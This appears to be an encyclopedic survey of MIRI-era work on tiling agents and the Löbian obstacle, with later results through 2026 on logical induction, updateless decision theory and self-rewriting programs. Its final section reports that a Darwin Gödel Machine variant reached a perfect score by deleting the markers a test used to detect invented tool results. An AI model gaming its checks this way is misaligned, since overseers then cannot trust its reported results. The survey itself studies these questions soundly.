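- The parent wants to build the child. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, whatever the child does will come with a proof that it is safe for κ steps, and by the axiom it is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the child takes one harmless step, which makes κ steps in all.
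- The grandparent wants to build the parent, and can repeat the parent's argument word for word.

Seen from outside, the grandparent's theorem with κ = 3 covers building the parent, building the child and writing the numbers. It relies on the parent's theorem with κ = 2, which relies on the child's with κ = 1. But the agents all prove the same sentence about κ steps, without counting down, and the theory never gets weaker. Since the theorem is true for every value of κ, we can set κ to a million and conclude that the grandparent's decision is safe for a million steps.

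The agent can't follow this last piece of reasoning. We know that κ may be any number, but the agent can't even prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, it would have the whole soundness schema for its own theory, restricted to statements that don't mention κ, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. So the agent acts on a guarantee of safety for κ steps without being able to rule out that κ is 0, in which case the guarantee is empty. It's hard to say what it would mean for a rational agent to believe such a theory. The theory also proves no more about ordinary arithmetic than PA does, because putting 0 for κ in any of its proofs gives a proof in PA.

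An agent of this kind passes the test of self-approval, since it can approve its own program for future decisions. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, Yudkowsky thought that it failed the test in spirit, since it trusts a later version of itself only because that version is later. If it sees an exact copy facing the same decision, it can't rely on the copy's choice instead of working out the decision itself.

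### The procrastination paradox

Too much trust causes a different problem, which Yudkowsky described in a technical report in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares explain it with an agent that wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. At each step the agent can either press the button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons: "If I don't press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or have a proof that it will get pressed later. Either way it gets pressed, so I don't need to press it now." The agent reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

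Herreshoff's conditional chain has this problem. Each theory trusts the next about every kind of statement, including those that set no deadline, such as "the button will get pressed at some time". Each agent can therefore prove that leaving the button to its offspring is fine. In effect, the agents are waiting for the generation in which ZF's contradiction turns up and trust ends, since that agent would have to press the button itself, but that generation never comes. The agents' false belief about set theory therefore keeps the button from being pressed, even though their goal has nothing to do with set theory.

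The sound chain avoids the paradox because its agents trust their offspring only about claims that something never happens. A parametric agent avoids it because it has to state its goal in terms of κ, for example as "the button gets pressed now or within κ steps". If κ is 0, the agent can meet this goal only by pressing the button now. It can't rule out that κ is 0, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button.

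An agent that uses an ordinary theory, such as set theory, also presses the button, because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that its successor will press it. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They add that the paradox doesn't depend much on formal proofs, since it arises whenever an agent trusts its successor's reasoning enough.

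### Weaver's assertible statements

Weaver attended the December 2013 workshop. In his paper, dated 20 December, the agent may act on more kinds of statement than before. A statement is *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. Weaver adds this notion to PA with axioms such as "if X, then X is assertible". If each of X(0), X(1), X(2) and so on is assertible, then so is "for every n, X(n)".

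Weaver leaves out the step from "X is assertible" to X, because accepting it would mean endorsing all justifications at once, including those that use the step itself. He also does not assume that "X or not X" holds for every statement about assertibility. Another axiom states that the theory's own basic axioms are assertible. The theory can then show, line by line, that any of its proofs contains only assertible statements, so it proves that everything it proves is assertible. Löb's theorem causes no problem here, because it requires a step from "X is assertible" to X. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the theory proves neither a false statement of arithmetic nor that such a statement is assertible.

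The agent then follows what Weaver calls the box rule, under which "X is assertible" permits any action that X would permit. If an assistant that uses the same theory reports a proof of X, the agent can act on the report without checking the proof. The agent can also act on "for every n, I can prove φ(n)" as though it had proved "for every n, φ(n)", although it still can't prove the second statement. Weaver's rule covers this case and also "X is true or X is provable", while a simpler rule that accepts "X is provable" in place of X would cover neither.

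The rule does not let the agent delegate decisions in general. Accepting one reported proof is easier than approving in advance everything another agent may do. Weaver suggests restricting the second agent to proving theorems, but this abandons Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's goal.

For agents that do act, Weaver's construction uses unknown numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each larger by one than the next. The first agent must prove that its action makes the goal assertible to depth κ₁, and the second must do the same for κ₂. Depth 2, for example, means "it is assertible that the goal is assertible". All the agents use the same theory, and each can approve the next. But ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, so the κs can't all be ordinary. Weaver admits that the solution is "nonstandard" and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard one. The construction also seems to allow procrastination,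 because the first agent only has to prove that the second will act in some way, and building a third agent counts as acting.

### Sensors and set theory

The offspring considered so far know nothing about the world that their parents don't. An offspring with a camera or a thermometer will act on facts that its parent can't know in advance. If the parent checked the offspring's behaviour for every possible combination of readings, it would be doing the case-by-case reasoning that the Vingean principle rules out.

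Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore look for a general statement that whatever the offspring comes to believe from its sensors is true. To express this, the parent must be able to refer to an offspring whose theory grows as readings come in, and to what is true in the world those readings describe. They do this in set theory, using a set to represent the environment. If the offspring reasons in ZF, the parent must also assume that ZF's axioms describe some possible collection of sets. The parent then needs a stronger theory, ZF+1, and the grandparent needs ZF+2. This brings back the descending chain of theories, now with set theory at the bottom. The draft suggests that parametric polymorphism could probably remove the chain again, but gives no proof.

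The table compares the methods without sensors. "Next theory only" means an agent can rely on what its offspring's theory proves, but not on what its own proves.

| Method | Unending trust | From each case to all cases | Self-approval | Outside proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descending chain | No | Next theory only | No | Next theory only |
| Herreshoff's conditional chain | Yes | Next theory only | No | Next theory only |
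| Fallenstein and Christiano's sound chain | Yes, for "never" goals | Next theory only, for "never" claims | No | Next theory only, for "never" claims |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, for goals stated in κ steps | Only if κ > 0 | Yes, for future decisions | No |
| Weaver's assertibility | Only with the nonstandard κs | For acting, not for proving | No | Yes, for acting on a reported proof |

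## Probability, objections and later results, 2013 to 2026

### A coin that only one component has seen

The methods described so far rely on the fact that a proof stays valid whatever the agent learns later. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. Probabilistic reasoning lacks it, because a single new fact can lower a probability from 90% to 1%.

The draft uses a coin example to show why this matters. An agent takes an action only if it expects to earn at least $20. One action pays $50 if a fair coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. The average is $30 (the draft misprints it as $25), so the action passes. Suppose the agent has the two-part design from the register example, in which one component suggests actions and another checks them. The suggester has seen the coin and proposes the action only on tails. The checker hasn't seen the coin, so it calculates an average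 of $30 and approves. The agent therefore earns $10 whenever it takes this action.

A hostile suggester could only waste time when the checker required proofs, but here it can do damage even though the checker's arithmetic is correct. The checker would have to take into account that the suggester proposed the action, which would require a model of how the suggester chooses actions. A parent that wanted to approve this design would then have to understand the suggester as well as the checker.

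The draft's last problem is that three familiar decision rules are inadequate for agents with limited computing power. An agent that *maximizes* must take the best available action, but a limited agent can't compare all its options, and its parent can't prove that it will find the best one. An agent that *satisfices* accepts anything above a threshold, which is too weak because a parent content with $20 can approve an offspring that earns $20 when a million is easily available. The third rule comes from the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s. It replaces its current program with another when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Yudkowsky calls this rule underspecified because many different changes may pass the test, including some that bring a tiny gain and hinder a larger one.

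### "You assign me less than 30%"

An agent that reasons with probabilities also has to reason about its own probabilities, and this leads to a paradox of self-reference. For example, an agent that always knows exactly what probabilities it assigns can't consistently assign any probability to the sentence "you assign me less than 30%". If it assigns less than 30%, the sentence is true and the agent knows this, so it should assign 100%. If it assigns 30% or more, the sentence is false and the agent knows this too, so it should assign 0%.

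Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász found a way out, which they circulated in June 2013 as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Their agent knows its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but never exactly:

> If the probability of X lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it lies strictly between a and b.

The agent can now give the sentence a probability of exactly 30%. It is certain that this probability lies between 29.9% and 30.1%, and also between 29.999% and 30.001%, but it gives only a 30% chance that the probability is below 30%. They proved that probabilities can satisfy this rule for every sentence at once without contradiction.

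Their proof shows that such an assignment exists, but no program can calculate it. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, someone involved in the work reported an algorithm that almost has this property if it can consult a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can determine whether any program will finish. The researchers had no algorithm that had the property and was certain of having it. The same commenter concluded that probability "softens the impossibility proofs, but we still lack possibility proofs". Another reader asked what the formulas had to do with an AI and its successor, which was a fair question because the result describes what an agent can believe about itself and gives no rule for approving another agent.

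### The dispute over relevance

Jonah Sinick, who had a background in mathematics, objected to the draft's model in the same discussion. He wrote that there were so many possible models of AI that work on any one of them would probably never matter. He argued that to justify the research, MIRI had to show that its model wasn't just one of, say, 10¹⁰ about equally likely candidates. He suggested that one could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own evaluation of positions. He expected the first general AI to consist of many interacting specialized modules, without a mathematically defined utility function.

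Sinick thought that researchers should wait until the design of advanced AI became clearer. He wrote that the first bridge builders faced trillions of combinations of materials and shapes, and that their search would have been hopeless without experiments. A discovery such as "this material is too weak" ruled out a huge number of combinations at once.

Yudkowsky replied that, by this argument, sixty years of AI research could have taught nobody anything, because every new program is unique. He said that ideas carry over from one design to another, and gave the example of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which had helped critics like him say precisely what was wrong with it. He would count it as a success for the draft if someone listed five key properties that the tiling design lacked.

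Part of the disagreement was about timing. Sinick believed no known research programme had a reasonable chance of producing general AI, and said he would have to rethink his position entirely if he was wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in the same thread, said that if he gave any significant weight to AI arriving within a few decades, his views about the most pressing tasks "would almost certainly be different". The argument from distant timelines has since become much weaker. Sinick's doubt about the model has held up better, because today's AI systems don't choose their actions by proving theorems.

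### Small risks over many changes

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, found MIRI's model mostly reasonable but thought it distinguished self-modification too sharply from ordinary learning, which also changes a system. He doubted that an AI could prove its changes safe, or that it needed to.

Yudkowsky, who had a billion successive changes in mind, repeated his point that small independent risks add up. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over a million changes is about 63%.

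This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from one change to the next. One reply pointed out that if the first change carries a risk of 1%, the second 0.1%, the third 0.01% and so on, the total stays below 2% however many changes follow. Another commenter doubted that risks would fall like this without a great deal of outside help. The risks also have to fall fast enough. If they were 1%, half of 1%, a third of 1% and so on, the chance of disaster would reach about 19% after a billion changes and keep growing. So something other than proof could keep the total small, but anyone proposing an alternative would have to explain why later changes would be so much safer than earlier ones.

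Steinhardt suggested *martingales*, random quantities whose expected next value equals their present value. Fallenstein illustrated the idea with a civilization that controls some share of the universe's resources and dies out if its share reaches zero. If it controls 90% and its strategy never lowers its expected share, its average share at any later time is at least 90%. Since no share can exceed 100%, the chance that it survives must also be at least 90%. The civilization can take risks at every step, as long as possible gains balance possible losses. For an AI, some measure of quality that reaches zero only in a catastrophe would take the place of resources.

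Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, since it doesn't say how to find such a measure or keep it from falling. Steinhardt considered the restatement useful because it suggests accepting a risk only if you expect to learn enough from it to reduce later risks. Yudkowsky asked where the first statistical guarantees would come from, since he thought tests on past cases would stop being reliable whenever the situation changed. Another commenter objected that not all statistical tests require cases of the same kind.

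In a later exchange with Fallenstein, Steinhardt drew on his experience with program analysis, the field that proves facts about software. No method can settle every question about every program, but engineers still verify complex systems by choosing designs that are easy to reason about. Steinhardt argued that an AI could do the same, for instance by dividing the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and checking every transition between them.

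Fallenstein agreed that Steinhardt's methods work for programs that the checker can analyse, but argued that the first AI in a long line would also need assurance about the millionth, which the 999,999th will design on principles the first can't understand. The first AI can get that assurance only from a general argument that each AI builds safe successors, and Löb's theorem obstructs such arguments. Fallenstein and Steinhardt didn't settle whether an AI needs one at the outset. If each AI only has to check its immediate successor in detail, Steinhardt's methods may be enough, provided that each successor is simple enough for its parent to analyse.

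### Agents that bet on mathematics

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced *logical induction*, a way for a program to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which traders buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true, and the price of a ticket is the program's probability for that statement. The program sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

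Sam Eisenstat used this to prove a tiling result. Every day an agent chooses between two actions and takes the one it expects to be worth more. It can also consider handing its next few choices to another program. Under Eisenstat's assumptions, the expected gain from handing them over shrinks to zero or becomes negative as time passes, so the agent learns to trust its own future choices at least as much as the other program's.

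The assumptions exclude most of the hard cases:

- The other program must be fast and must ignore both its surroundings and the agent's probabilities. The proof replaces the program's choices with an explicit list of actions, so the agent trusts itself only over programs that it can simulate in full. The Vingean principle was about programs that it can't simulate.
- Rewards depend only on the actions taken, through a formula that the agent knows. The environment can't contain anyone who predicts the agent and responds to the prediction.
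- The agent must judge its options well even in a world where the other program made its last few choices. Learning doesn't guarantee this, because an agent gets little evidence about things that it never does, and rewriting itself is usually one of them.
- The number of choices handed over must stay fixed. Over longer stretches, small doubts about each step can add up. Someone might be able to reach a distant island by swimming steadily, yet stay on the beach for fear of giving up halfway.

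Another line of work changes the rules for beliefs. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Seth Ahrenbach examines the standard logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. Many of them imply that an agent believes "if I believe X, then X" for every X. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences like Löb's L, it believes everything. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker sets of axioms that avoid this. With these axioms, a reflective agent's beliefs can be consistent, but this doesn't show that the agent can safely build a successor.

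### Trust by expected utility

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport return to the problem of tiling for agents that maximize expected utility, which the draft left open. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self.

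A thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging* shows that many agents fail this test. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10. On tails it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on the result refuses. Before the flip, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself into one that pays.

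*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. It pays the $10, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

In UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, meaning its response to everything it might observe. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. They assume that the environment is fair, so it rewards outward behaviour and not how the agent thinks. A robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron then does no better than one that pretends to use the iron and afterwards behaves the same way. But little about trust follows from the theorem, because the agent makes all its decisions in advance and has no later decision to trust.

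The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. This comes closer to the Vingean principle, but an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a green or a red button twice, with its memory erased in between. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume that such coordination failures don't occur.

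1. Suppose the agent considers a modification that will force a particular response later. By fairness, this is worth the same as only pretending to modify itself and giving that response anyway.
2. The forced response is at most as good as the best possible response.
3. The agent expects its own decision rule to do as well as the best possible response, even though it doesn't know which response the rule will choose.
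4. It knows that it will follow this rule, so it expects to do at least as well by leaving itself alone.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Demski and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

The theorem also allows only a narrow kind of self-modification: each change must be certain to work, may alter only one response and may not trigger further changes. It shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, so the agent may be indifferent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that could approve a successor with more memory and better methods. A UDT agent that sees no advantage in forcing its own later choices still falls short of that goal.

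It is also unclear how to build such an agent with limited computing power. Logical induction can handle much of an agent's reasoning about its own probabilities, but a UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions that might solve this problem, but offer them as conjectures.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption in step 3. The agent may undervalue its future choice, as long as its average error over all rounds so far shrinks to zero as it learns. A learning agent could more plausibly meet this condition. But the average can shrink to zero even if large errors keep occurring, provided they become rare enough, so the condition alone doesn't rule out the occasional disastrous change that worried Yudkowsky.

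### Changes judged by tests

Programs that rewrite themselves now exist, and they accept changes based on tests, which Yudkowsky considered unsuitable for code that affects an agent's goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, drops the Gödel machine's requirement of proof. It uses a language model to edit the code of a coding agent, tries each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, meant to stop the agent from inventing the results of tools that it hadn't run, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such inventions. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that high-scoring versions, which such systems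 usually favour in the expectation of better changes later, often don't lead to them. Their own system judges a version by its descendants' test scores instead. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a June 2026 post on systems that keep learning, still links to Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement.
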